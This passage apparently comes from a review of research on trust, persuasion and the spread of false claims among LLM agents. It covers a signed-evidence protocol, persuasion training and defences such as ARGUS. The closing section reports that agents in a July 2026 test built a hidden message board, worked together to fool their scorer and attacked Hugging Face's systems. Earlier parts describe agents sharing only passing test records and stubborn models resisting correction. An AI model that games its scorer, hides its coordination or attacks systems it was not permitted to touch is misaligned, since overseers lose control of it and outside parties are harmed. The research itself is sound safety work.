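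Rahman and Kim name several limits, including three on the log's protection. The log protects only the decisions that someone has connected to it. An old entry justifies skipping the step forever unless the designer adds an expiry date. An attacker who obtains the log's key can forge entries.

### 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records, replayed messages and widened grants. The messages came from real runs in which software executed tests, fetched web pages and wrote files. Ghosh labelled each message by what had actually happened. He also modelled what a receiver could catch under six deployed protocols.

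| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signed Agent Card (A2A 1.0) | 712 |
| Messages signed by the sender (uAgents) | 702 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Proof that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions (Mastercard's Verifiable Intent) | 509 |
| Signed payment permissions (AP2) | 504 |
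| PCM | 10 |

A log alone, such as SCITT's, isn't enough to prove a claim. SCITT has no rule connecting a claim to the records attached to it, so a sender can cite a genuine record of one thing in support of another. A receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and signed web requests still accepted 365 lies.

All 10 lies that PCM accepted rested on records that had once been accurate. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

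PCM rejected 626 of the remaining lies and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver that treated unproven messages as proven would accept 86 lies. One that acted only on fully accepted messages would lose some honest ones, because PCM fully accepted 69 of the 83 ordinary honest messages, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 2. Both rejected messages truthfully reported reaching a web server, but the server had returned a page-not-found error, which was logged as a failure. PCM also rejected 18 of 35 true messages written in unusual forms, such as a whole number given as 12000.0.

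The design of the comparison with the other protocols favours PCM. Ghosh designed PCM, chose the kinds of lie and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications, without running their software. He added those models after seeing PCM's results. The two payment protocols are meant only to show that someone authorised a purchase, but 450 of the lies concerned tests, web servers and files. Ghosh also revised PCM's rules after testing it on an earlier version of the benchmark, where it accepted 23 of 687 lies, including six in which the approval was for a smaller refund or a different call. He then tested it again on a slightly larger set that included those 687 lies. PCM still missed two of his four original targets, accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims (it proved 97.4%). A test by an outside team using its own lies would give a better estimate than 1.4%.

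The median message took 1.22 milliseconds to verify with one program and 0.80 milliseconds with a second that Ghosh wrote separately. Both programs gave the same result for all 926 messages. A message with one claim takes up 4 to 6 kilobytes. The language model never has to read the evidence, so the evidence uses no tokens. The sender waits about a second for the signer to sign a version of the log that includes its latest records.

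### What no log can show

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge messages, grants and records, because the current version uses one key for all three. Moving trust to the signer still makes sense if the signer is a small program on another machine that never reads emails or web pages, since planted text can't manipulate it. The receiver also has to trust the executor to report accurately and Alice to approve sensibly.

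A record shows only that something happened once, so Ghosh advises receivers to refuse evidence older than some limit, or older than the last change to whatever it concerns. A receiver that holds a file can also compute its hash and compare it with the one in the claim. For a later version, Ghosh has designed evidence that includes everything the agent did after the cited event, which would expose a failure since then.

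When senders can choose which signed records to share, they can leave out failures. If a test fails at random nine times in ten, an agent that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one pass, and it can send only the record of a passing run. That record would prove that the test passed, even though the test usually fails.

PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a web server, and that it wrote a particular file. A customer-service agent may argue that the customer will leave if refused a refund, and a testing agent may suggest that a rounding error is the most likely cause of a bug. No log record exists for opinions, forecasts and arguments like these, or for most of the answers that agents exchange in multi-agent debate. A log can show that an agent ran a calculation, but the reader still has to judge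 whether the calculation supports the answer.

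## Can models be trained to resist bad arguments and accept good ones?

Training can improve how an agent weighs a peer's argument when no log can confirm it and the agent has to rely on what it already knows. In the clearest case, a large open-weight model kept correct answers under pressure 80% of the time after training, up from 55%, and also became better at adopting correct answers from others. Instructions rarely improved both. But the trained model seems to have learned to compare how likely each answer is, with little sign that it learned to judge arguments. Comparing likelihoods may not help with reports about things a model can't know in advance, such as whether a test passed.

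Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Preference training shows the model two replies to the same message, one marked as better, and makes the better reply more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning, which PROVE used, rewards the model for replies it writes itself. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce example replies.

### Dialogue trees

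*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) proposed Persuasion-Balanced Training, which uses equal numbers of examples of resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones. The examples come from discussions of trivia questions between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models first answer separately, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns replying, for at most four turns in all. At each turn, the speaker writes several replies under different instructions. A persuader is told to appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a listener is told to be accepting or resistant. Each reply starts a new branch, so the conversation forms a tree. A branch ends when the models agree.

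Every reply then gets a score:

score = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies to it

A reply therefore earns credit for being right and for leading to right answers later. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, model A has answered Canberra, and model B has answered Sydney.

| Reply | Own point | Points from later replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A insists on Canberra | 1 | 1 | 2 |
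| A gives way to Sydney | 0 | 0 (they agree, so the branch ends) | 0 |
| B, after A insists, accepts Canberra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, after A insists, sticks to Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training compares alternative replies to the same message. A scores 2 for keeping its answer and 0 for giving in, so this pair is an example of resisting a wrong peer. B scores 1 for changing its answer and 0 for keeping it, so this pair is an example of accepting a correct one.

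Adding up the scores can favor a wrong reply. Suppose A had started with Sydney and B with Canberra. If A switches to Canberra, its reply scores 1 and the branch ends. If A insists on Sydney, its reply scores 0, but B may then answer Canberra in both of its replies. That brings the total for A's wrong reply to 2, so it beats the correct one. Such pairs can't have dominated the training data, since the trained models did learn to accept correct answers.

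The trees contained more examples of resisting than of accepting, so the researchers discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two. They first trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the better replies, then used preference training on the pairs. For comparison, they also trained some versions on resisting examples only and others on accepting examples only.

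### Training in one direction

The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs. In the misinformation test, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. In the "Are you sure?" test, the model answers a trivia question, receives the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then gives a final answer. In the mixed test, the model joins a stored conversation. In half the cases, its side has the correct answer and the other speaker argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles are reversed.

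| Test | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation adopted (lower is better) | 60.8 | 85.8 | 15.1 | 22.7 |
| Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | 73.1 | 65.2 | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 40.1 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 73.4 |
| Mixed test: keeps the correct answer | 54.5 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 80.4 |
| Mixed test: adopts the correct answer | 61.5 | 66.2 | 13.7 | 68.7 |

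The resist-only model would be the best choice if misinformation were the only test, but it adopted a correct answer in just 13.7% of cases. It also lost 29 points on ordinary trivia questions before anyone challenged it, because in some runs training produced a model that refused to answer. In the mixed test, it was no better than the untrained model at keeping correct answers. In one example, its partner correctly said that Martin Peters scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and the resist-only model replied that the goal was an own goal by a German player.

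Accept-only training made the model too accepting, and it adopted misinformation 25 points more often than before. Balanced training eliminated the 33-point drop in accuracy when the model was asked "Are you sure?" and didn't change its accuracy on unchallenged questions. The model adopted misinformation 7.6 points more often after balanced training than after resist-only training, though the resist-only rate varied widely between runs.

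### Does this escape the trade-off?

In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, skeptical instructions moved models along the Resistance–Receptivity frontier, raising one score and lowering the other. The mixed test has two scores like these, and training raised their total.

| Model | Keeps correct, before → after | Adopts correct, before → after | Total, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.3 → 53.0 | 65.6 → 59.2 | 91 → 112 |
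| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 → 61.7 | 59.2 → 60.2 | 86 → 122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 → 80.4 | 61.5 → 68.7 | 116 → 149 |

An agent that yields at random gets a total of 100. The untrained small models scored below 100 because they abandoned correct answers more often than they adopted them. After training, all three scored above 100, though Mistral improved in one direction and got worse in the other. Average accuracy over both halves of the test rose from 48.9% to 63.9% across the three models.

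Training can teach a model to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, which an instruction can't do. Training works because thousands of examples with known answers can teach the model to apply knowledge it already has but wasn't using.

These totals aren't directly comparable with Hussain and Nielbo's scores, because their models had given the starting answer themselves. Here a stored conversation supplied it, so a model may have had little tendency to favor the answer it was supposed to defend. The test conversations were also generated by the same procedure, and from the same trivia collection, as the training data. The misinformation test used other question sets, and the gain there suggests that at least the resistance wasn't specific to those conversations.

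### A stronger and a weaker teammate

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had Llama 70B and Llama 8B discuss 1,000 trivia questions. Without training, accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model started, which is 82% of the gap between the two models' solo scores. Both models first answered separately, so the one that started the discussion was the first to read the other's answer and respond. If the stronger model switched to the weaker model's answer at that point, the two agreed and the discussion ended.

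When the researchers trained only the stronger model, the order mattered much less, and the gap shrank to 18% of the solo difference. Average team accuracy rose modestly, from 71.7% to 74.2%. The trained team was only about as good as its stronger member, Llama 70B, which had scored 73.1% alone on 1,000 questions from the same trivia collection.

Discussion helped more on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. After discussion, the untrained team averaged 78.5% when the small model started and 73.2% when the large one did. With the trained large model, the team averaged 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. Training on trivia therefore made the team less sensitive to order on a different kind of question, mainly by raising accuracy when the large model started.

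### What the trained model learned

To find out why a trained model changes its answer, the researchers took cases from the mixed test in which Llama 3.1 8B either kept its answer or adopted the other speaker's. They then tried to predict its choice from six features, including the probability the model gave to each answer, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was correct. The prediction was right 96.4% of the time. Using only the two probabilities, it was right 95.9% of the time, and none of the other features was significant. By their account, the model switches when the proposed answer seems likely to it and its current one doesn't. (The printed coefficients have the opposite signs, possibly because of how the researchers coded the outcome.)

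A model can recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. It may not recall who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, but once a peer names Martin Peters, it may rate that answer as more likely than the claim that Hurst was the only English scorer. The peer's message helps by suggesting an answer that the model can check against its own knowledge.

This strategy also prevents a peer from gaining an advantage by sounding certain. But it doesn't protect against false answers that the model itself finds likely, such as common misconceptions. Copies of one model would tend to find the same false answers likely, so training each of them this way wouldn't fix their correlated errors.

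The experiment also can't show whether the model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, because none of the six features measured an argument's quality. If the probabilities were taken after the model had read the discussion, they already include any effect of the argument. A cleaner test would attach good and bad arguments to the same answer and see whether the model responds to them differently.

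### A quiz with unreliable peers

*Persuasion-Balanced Training* trained models on conversations. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, first posted in August 2025, compared prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning on the KAIROS benchmark. KAIROS simulates a quiz contest, with 3,000 test questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity.

The benchmark first has each model answer every question alone. It then shows the model four earlier rounds, in which its peers agreed with it between 0% and 100% of the time, followed by the current question with answers from three to six peers. Each peer either supports the model's original answer, opposes it with the most plausible wrong option, or opposes it with an easier alternative, which is an implausible wrong option if the model was right and the correct answer if it was wrong.

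This design limits what a model can gain from its peers. When the model is right, only the supporting peers are right, and when it is wrong, only the easy opponents are right. Each peer is therefore right about a third of the time. The untrained models, answering alone, were right 55% of the time, so a model that ignored its peers would do fairly well. The earlier rounds also show whether a peer agreed with the model, which indicates the peer's reliability only to the extent that the model was right in those rounds.

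The researchers tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has a model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The best version rewarded only a correct final answer and let the model reason freely. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The figures for untrained models and supervised training alone are weighted averages of the paper's results by subject area.

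| Method | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| Supervised training | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 60.7 |

Prompts had less effect. Among untrained models, the Empowered Persona prompt reached 52.4% with peers and Reflection reached 48.2%. Supervised training did the most damage, lowering the share of correct answers models kept by 16.3 points and raising the share of wrong answers they corrected by only 6.6 points.

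Reinforcement learning made the models much better at the questions, but reading peers' responses still lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 3.7 points before training. The paper's abstract therefore reports that the best method lowered robustness to social influence, measured as the relative change in accuracy when peers are present. Based on the table's averages, that change was −7.5% after training and −6.8% before.

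An appendix gives the opposite ranking, with an average drop of 7.3% for reinforcement learning and 7.7% for untrained models. But one entry in the untrained average, for Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning questions, matches the results of the Empowered Persona prompt. Replacing it with the untrained model's own results lowers the average to about 6.6%, which agrees with the abstract. The difference between reinforcement learning and no training is under a percentage point, so the more important result is that training on correct answers made the models better at solving questions but barely changed how they handled peers.

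Including peers in the training data made Qwen2.5 7B harder for peers to mislead. On 334 logic and reasoning puzzles, the version trained without peers scored 83.5% alone and 65.3% with peers, while the version trained with peers scored 76.7% alone and 74.3% with peers. Choosing the version with the better solo score would have meant choosing the one that peers misled more.

The researchers also tried rewarding models for arguing with themselves in different voices, such as a curious one and a sceptical one, before answering. This improved neither accuracy nor robustness compared with rewarding only correct answers, perhaps because a model can write a debate without weighing the arguments in it.

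*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026), the published version, draws different conclusions from the 2025 version. It reports that larger models resist social influence better than smaller ones and benefit from prompts, and that carefully configured reinforcement learning improves both robustness and overall performance in the smaller models. In the 2025 version, the relative loss of accuracy was larger for the 14-billion-parameter models (12.2%) than for those with 3 billion (6.3%). The effect of size therefore seems to depend on which models and training methods are studied.

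### Learning whom to believe

A model that can't judge whether an answer is right may still be able to judge how reliable its source is. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained models to do this from a record of past rounds.

They first tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would teach this skill. Small models saw five earlier rounds and then a new question, with answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The models were rewarded for a correct final answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B reached 86.5% accuracy when it saw the peers' reasoning and 73.0% when it saw only their answers.

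When the researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the one that had been reliable was now wrong, accuracy fell only to 81.1% with the peers' reasoning visible. A model that relied on the peers' records should have done much worse, so this one was mostly judging the new answers instead. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7% with visible reasoning and to 5.4% with answers alone. One of the two peers had always been right during training, so the model could earn its reward for correct answers by choosing between them. It had little reason to solve the problem itself, so it learned to conform.

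Zhou and colleagues' method therefore splits the task in two:

1. The model reads only the record of earlier rounds, summarises how each peer did, and names the most trustworthy one. It can't see the new question yet, so it can't use clues from the new answers.
2. The model reads its own summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, and then gives its answer.

Training rewards each step separately. In the first step, the model gets 1 point for naming the reliable peer and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is rewarded for a correct answer. The separation is necessary. Adding the reward for naming the peer to a version that received everything at once lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% on mathematics with answers only, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers.

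The main tests used four peers. In the adversarial version, all four ran on the same model. One was given the correct answer and justified it, while the other three slipped errors into their answers. The table shows accuracy in percent for two trained Qwen3 models that saw only the peers' answers to the new question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows how often the model named the reliable peer, compared with 25% for guessing.

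| Model and questions | Alone | With peers, no record | With the two-step method | Named the reliable peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 70.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 71.1 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 55.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 52.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

The method works much less reliably on the harder GPQA questions, probably because the record doesn't mark which past answers were correct. The model has to judge them from its own knowledge, so it struggles to recognise a good peer on the subjects where it most needs one. Larger models identified the good peer more easily. Without training, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer in 92.5% of GPQA cases, and the two-step method raised its accuracy from 90.0% when answering alone to 97.5%.

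The test sets were small, with 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, so the 12.5-point gain for Qwen3 4B on GPQA amounts to five questions. Not all of the gain comes from training. The two small Qwen3 models ran in 16 combinations of model, question set, peer type and reasoning visibility. Average accuracy across all 16 was as follows.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| With peers, no record | 62.9 | 65.0 |
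| Two-step method | 68.8 | 73.6 |

Splitting the task raised accuracy by 5.9 points without training, and training added another 4.8. A designer who can't retrain a model could get part of the benefit by having it review its peers' record before it sees the new question.

### When a good peer goes wrong

The method makes models rely on a peer's record, so a peer whose behaviour changes can do more damage. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with their own method, making the reliable peer wrong and a previously unreliable one right. On MMLU-Pro, the trained Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 63.3%, below the 70.0% it scored alone. Untrained Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, below its solo score of 85.6%. GPT-5 mini fell only from 87.8% to 78.9%, close to its solo score of 80.0%, which suggests it checked its trusted peer's answers more than the other two models did.

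The researchers rightly treat these drops as proof that the models use the record. The drops also show how much relying on the record hurts when it is misleading. Based on Qwen3 4B's figures, using the record helps overall if it still points to the right peer on more than about 35% of questions. Peers that just make mistakes would easily meet that condition, but an attacker that builds up a good record before lying might not. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave changes in reliability to future work.

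### From quizzes to work

These methods all trained models on questions with short, known answers, which may limit how well the training would transfer to agents that act. A trained model can use facts from its training data to compare how likely two answers about the 1966 World Cup are, but that data contains nothing about whether a leap-year test failed ten minutes ago. Either test outcome is plausible, so the comparison gives a coding agent little reason to believe or doubt the testing agent's report.

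Judging peers by their record should transfer better, since a coding agent can learn over time which reports turned out to be true. But Zhou and colleagues' adversarial peers were simpler than real ones, because exactly one was always right. A model that must name the most trustworthy peer will name one even when nobody on the team is reliable for the task.

The rewards also give all errors equal weight. Balanced training used equal numbers of cases where yielding was right and where it was wrong, and a wrong quiz answer loses one point whatever the question. In working teams, some errors do far more harm than others. PROVE's reward came closer to reflecting this difference, since it penalised approving unseen work but not rejecting it.

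Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that making a model harder to persuade could also make it harder to control. In a quiz, the worst a stubborn model can do is give a wrong answer. But a working agent also receives corrections and instructions from its operator, sometimes relayed by another agent, and a model that has learned to hold its position might resist those too.

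## How can a false claim be kept from spreading among many agents?

An agent that weighs its peers' answers well can still mistake one claim for several if the claim reaches it by more than one route. Designers try to contain false claims by limiting how much agents talk, checking messages in transit, or cutting off agents that make many mistakes. One study found that agents that answered separately and then voted did at least as well as agents that debated, unless false material had reached most of them. Two defences that intervene more actively reduced the harm from false claims by roughly 30% to 40%. However, blocking messages or removing agents can also stop true claims.

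### How one mistake becomes a consensus

Suppose the testing agent misreads its log and reports that the leap-year test fails. The coding agent then writes in its status summary that leap-year handling is broken, and a documentation agent copies this into a list of known bugs. A release agent, which decides whether the billing program can ship, reads all three messages. The later two don't mention the log, so the release agent can't tell that all three come from the same log.

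Three independent reports can justify a change of mind when one can't. So if a release agent counts repetitions of one false report as independent agreement, it may hold back a working program.

Checking a conclusion doesn't help if nobody checks its premises. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment by Trivedi (2026), who showed models a forensic examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on an unsupported premise about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had enough knowledge to object.

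A system can attach the origin to every claim and count origins instead of messages. If the record of origins is accurate, this doesn't reduce the support for true claims. Merging similar messages, as *Belief Engine* does with near-duplicate arguments, is riskier. Three agents that independently ran the same test would write similar reports, and merging them would undercount real agreement.

### A number for spread

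Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applies the idea to false claims:

reproduction number = sum of the adoption probabilities for all sender–receiver pairs ÷ number of agents

An adoption probability is the chance that one agent adopts another's claim. If six agents all read one another, there are 30 pairs of reader and source. With an adoption probability of 0.216 for each pair, the reproduction number is 30 × 0.216 ÷ 6 = 1.08. If each agent read only two others, the reproduction number would be 0.43 at the same probability.

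Jamshidi reports a reproduction number of 1.08 for a team without a defence and 0.81 for a team with one. If we read these as multipliers per round, ten copies of a false claim grow to about 14.7 after five rounds at 1.08 and shrink to about 3.5 at 0.81.

False claims can persist even when the number is below 1, because agents also make new mistakes. If the team at 0.81 adds two new false claims each round, the total settles at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. In Jamshidi's measurements, the share of false claims grew by a factor of 1.34 from the first round to the last without the defence and by 1.08 with it. The defence slowed the growth but didn't reverse it, although the paper describes the change as a shift to "controlled attenuation".

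The formula also has no term for whether a claim is true. Making agents less likely to adopt one another's claims lowers the reproduction number, but it slows the spread of true claims as well.

### Agents that mean well

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* measured how a false claim spreads when no agent intends to deceive. The researchers had a language model write passages that pointed to a wrong answer and gave them to agents as extra information. The agents ran on open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) and answered commonsense, moral and multi-step factual questions.

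A relevant false passage cut a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the questions. Irrelevant passages, true or false, lowered it by at most 6 points, with one exception. Whether the passage read like a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference.

The researchers then formed teams of three agents and gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of them. In the debate version, the agents took turns for up to five rounds, then either voted or adopted the last speaker's answer. The researchers called this second method consensus. In the baseline, three copies answered separately, with the same number of them reading the passage, and their majority answer was used. The difference between the two versions therefore shows the effect of interaction.

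| Agents that read the false passage | Debate compared with separate answers |
|---|---|
| None | No detectable difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions when agents voted |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better with voting and 29 with consensus, though Llama gained only in some cases |

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading a misleading passage, and that agents err independently. If one of three agents has read the passage, a majority vote on their separate answers is right about 74% of the time, because the other two usually outvote the misled one. Debate can look robust for the same reason, even if no agent has corrected another. If all three have read the passage, the majority is right only 22% of the time, worse than one misled agent alone, so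 discussion has more room to improve on the vote. Even so, a debate among three misled agents scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't seen the passage.

Interaction was also expensive. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the separate answers.

When one agent had read the misleading passage, its peers switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate. As a reproduction number, this is well below 1, and over several rounds the teams converged instead of drifting towards the wrong answer. A peer that disagreed with the misled agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other agent it disagreed with. But the misled agent disagreed with its peers much more often than the others did, so it had more chances to persuade them. Peers adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when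 it spoke first.

A designer can limit this influence by having agents vote, so that the last speaker doesn't decide the answer. With one misled agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions for all three models and on the commonsense questions for GPT-OSS. With three misled agents, consensus did about as well or better. To choose between voting and consensus, a designer therefore needs a rough idea of how many agents have seen bad material.

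Discussion is worth keeping because it also spreads true claims. If three agents answer separately and only one knows the truth, that agent has just one vote in three. On the commonsense questions, one agent with a true passage gave its team 48% to 81% of the gain that three such agents gave, while one misled agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss that three caused. True claims thus spread better than false ones on those questions, though the gap was smaller on the factual questions and absent for GLM.

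The warning that supplied material may be unreliable helped most when all three agents had read the false passage. It raised accuracy in eight of nine cases, by up to 18 points with voting. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and no change was statistically significant. These tests had only about 100 to 150 questions each, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

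A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two models. The agents had already stated their solutions by then, so the researchers suggest that a remedy has to be applied during the discussion.

The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On the commonsense and moral questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage as the others, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage. All the agents on a team ran on the same model, and the speaking order never changed within a debate.

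### Regulating who hears whom

Jamshidi combines four measures in one defence:

1. An outside verifier splits each agent's answer into single claims and checks them.
2. Agents whose claims often fail the check get lower trust weights.
3. A message reaches another agent only with a certain probability, which rises with the sender's confidence and falls with the disagreement between the two agents.
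4. If more than 20% of an agent's claims fail, the system disables it.

Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In the runs shown in the table, an attacker influenced some of the agents. The agents were linked in a ring, all to one another, or in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have most of the links. Each cell gives the result without the defence, then with it.

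| Network | False claims (%) | Reproduction number | Growth in false claims, first round to last | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1 → 5.2 | 0.86 → 0.61 | 1.18 → 0.94 | 84.2 → 88.1 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 12.6 → 7.3 | 1.13 → 0.81 | 1.37 → 1.01 | 80.8 → 85.7 |
| Scale-free | 13.9 → 8.6 | 1.21 → 0.92 | 1.45 → 1.12 | 79.5 → 84.1 |

False claims spread least in the ring, where each agent receives messages only from its neighbours, and most in the network with hubs, which pass on whatever they adopt. The ring also slows true claims. This did little harm here, since most of these agents could answer the questions alone, but it could matter if only one agent held a fact that the whole team needed.

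In the main comparison, the defence cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. Verification alone accounted for 2.9 points of the 4.6-point drop in false claims. The defended team used only about 10% more tokens than the undefended team.

Stopping the discussion early worked almost as well as the defence. Without the defence, accuracy fell from 86.4% after one round to 76.2% after ten, and the share of false claims rose from 8.2% to 16.1%. The defended team was also more accurate after one round (88.1%) than after five, so further discussion lowered accuracy on these questions with or without the defence.

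The defence also acts on true claims, in at least three ways.

When Jamshidi lowered the threshold for disabling an agent from 20% to 10%, false claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. At the lower threshold, the system disabled almost two of its six agents on average and lost whatever they had right.

Jamshidi compared the verifier with human judgements on 1,000 claims and reports a false-positive rate of 4.1%. Because true claims vastly outnumber false ones, even a low rate affects many of them. Applied to the 77,293 claims the verifier classed as supported, this rate would mean about 3,200 true claims wrongly flagged, against roughly 5,200 false ones caught. This is a rough estimate because the published error rates don't quite agree.

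The rule for passing on messages favours a sender that agrees with its reader. When a lone agent is right and the others are wrong, its messages would therefore be the least likely to get through, while those of a confident agent in the majority would get through easily.

The defence also depends heavily on its verifier. When Jamshidi randomly disturbed 30% of the verifier's decisions, the share of false claims rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. The verifier seems to supply the measure of false claims too, so part of the improvement may only reflect how well agents satisfy the verifier. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the full defence, with 7.2% of claims false in most of the results and 8.1% in the cost analysis. The ranking of the networks is plausible, but I would not rely on the exact numbers until someone repeats the experiment.

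### Correcting messages in transit

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes ARGUS, which edits the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. On a limited number of channels, ARGUS places a corrective agent that reads each message before delivery.

1. In the first round, ARGUS picks the channels that lie on the most short routes between agents, while trying to cover as many different senders as it can.
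2. The corrective agent goes through each message sentence by sentence, looks for doubtful statements and compares them with what it knows.
3. If it finds a conflict, it rewrites the message with a correction and an argument for it. It also notes what the false claim seems intended to achieve.
4. In later rounds, ARGUS moves to the channels that are busy, central, or carrying messages that resemble the suspected goal.

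The researchers wrote 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight false arguments. They fed these arguments to a team of agents through one agent's instructions, a shared database or a tool. A judge model scored how far the final answer supported the false claim, from 0 to 10. The researchers call this score misinformation toxicity. Before any attack, toxicity was 1.28 and teams completed about 87% of tasks.

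Across four models from 2024 and early 2025, ARGUS cut toxicity under attack by about 28%, from 4.7 to 3.4. The paper's introduction gives 38%, which is the fall as a share of the increase the attack caused, so ARGUS reversed less than half of that increase. Task success rose by a reported 10%, apparently in relative terms, since the results by model average 71% without ARGUS and 78% with it.

G-Safeguard, an existing defence, instead removes the connections of agents that seem risky. This lowered toxicity for all four models, but two of them then completed slightly fewer tasks than under the attack alone. The removed links probably carried useful work too. ARGUS leaves the links in place, and task success rose for all four models.

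A corrective agent could still damage true messages. It judges claims by the knowledge in its own weights, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that recent information from outside will need other defences. In the billing example, the agent might "correct" a true report that the leap-year test has just failed, because the code looks right to it. Their main comparison covers only teams under attack, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Rewriting can also do more harm than blocking, since the receiver may not know the message has changed. If the original was signed, the signature would no longer match the edited text. A system could avoid both problems by attaching the correction as a note and leaving the message intact.

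Telling the corrective agent the truth about each false claim lowered toxicity under one kind of attack only from 3.5 to 3.3, so giving it more knowledge would probably help little. Much of the remaining harm may come through channels the agent didn't monitor.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents changed what they were trying to do after reading messages from other agents.

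OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. According to its technical report, the messages began in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store held a message board. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5, restricted it, and resumed the tests on July 7. A day later, agents had built a new board. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model whose training had overlapped with that of the earlier model.

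*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened next. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. A board that everyone can read works like a hub in Jamshidi's network, since one post can reach every agent that looks at it.

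One of the most influential claims on the board was false. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they had found a way to produce the code that counted as proof of success. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained that way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents had drawn the belief from a paper about the test, and the agent that started the board passed it on to a newcomer with a research dossier. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agents couldn't easily test the belief and tell the others.

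The newcomer became the board's main coordinator and set hundreds of agents to work on fooling the scorer. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer operated.

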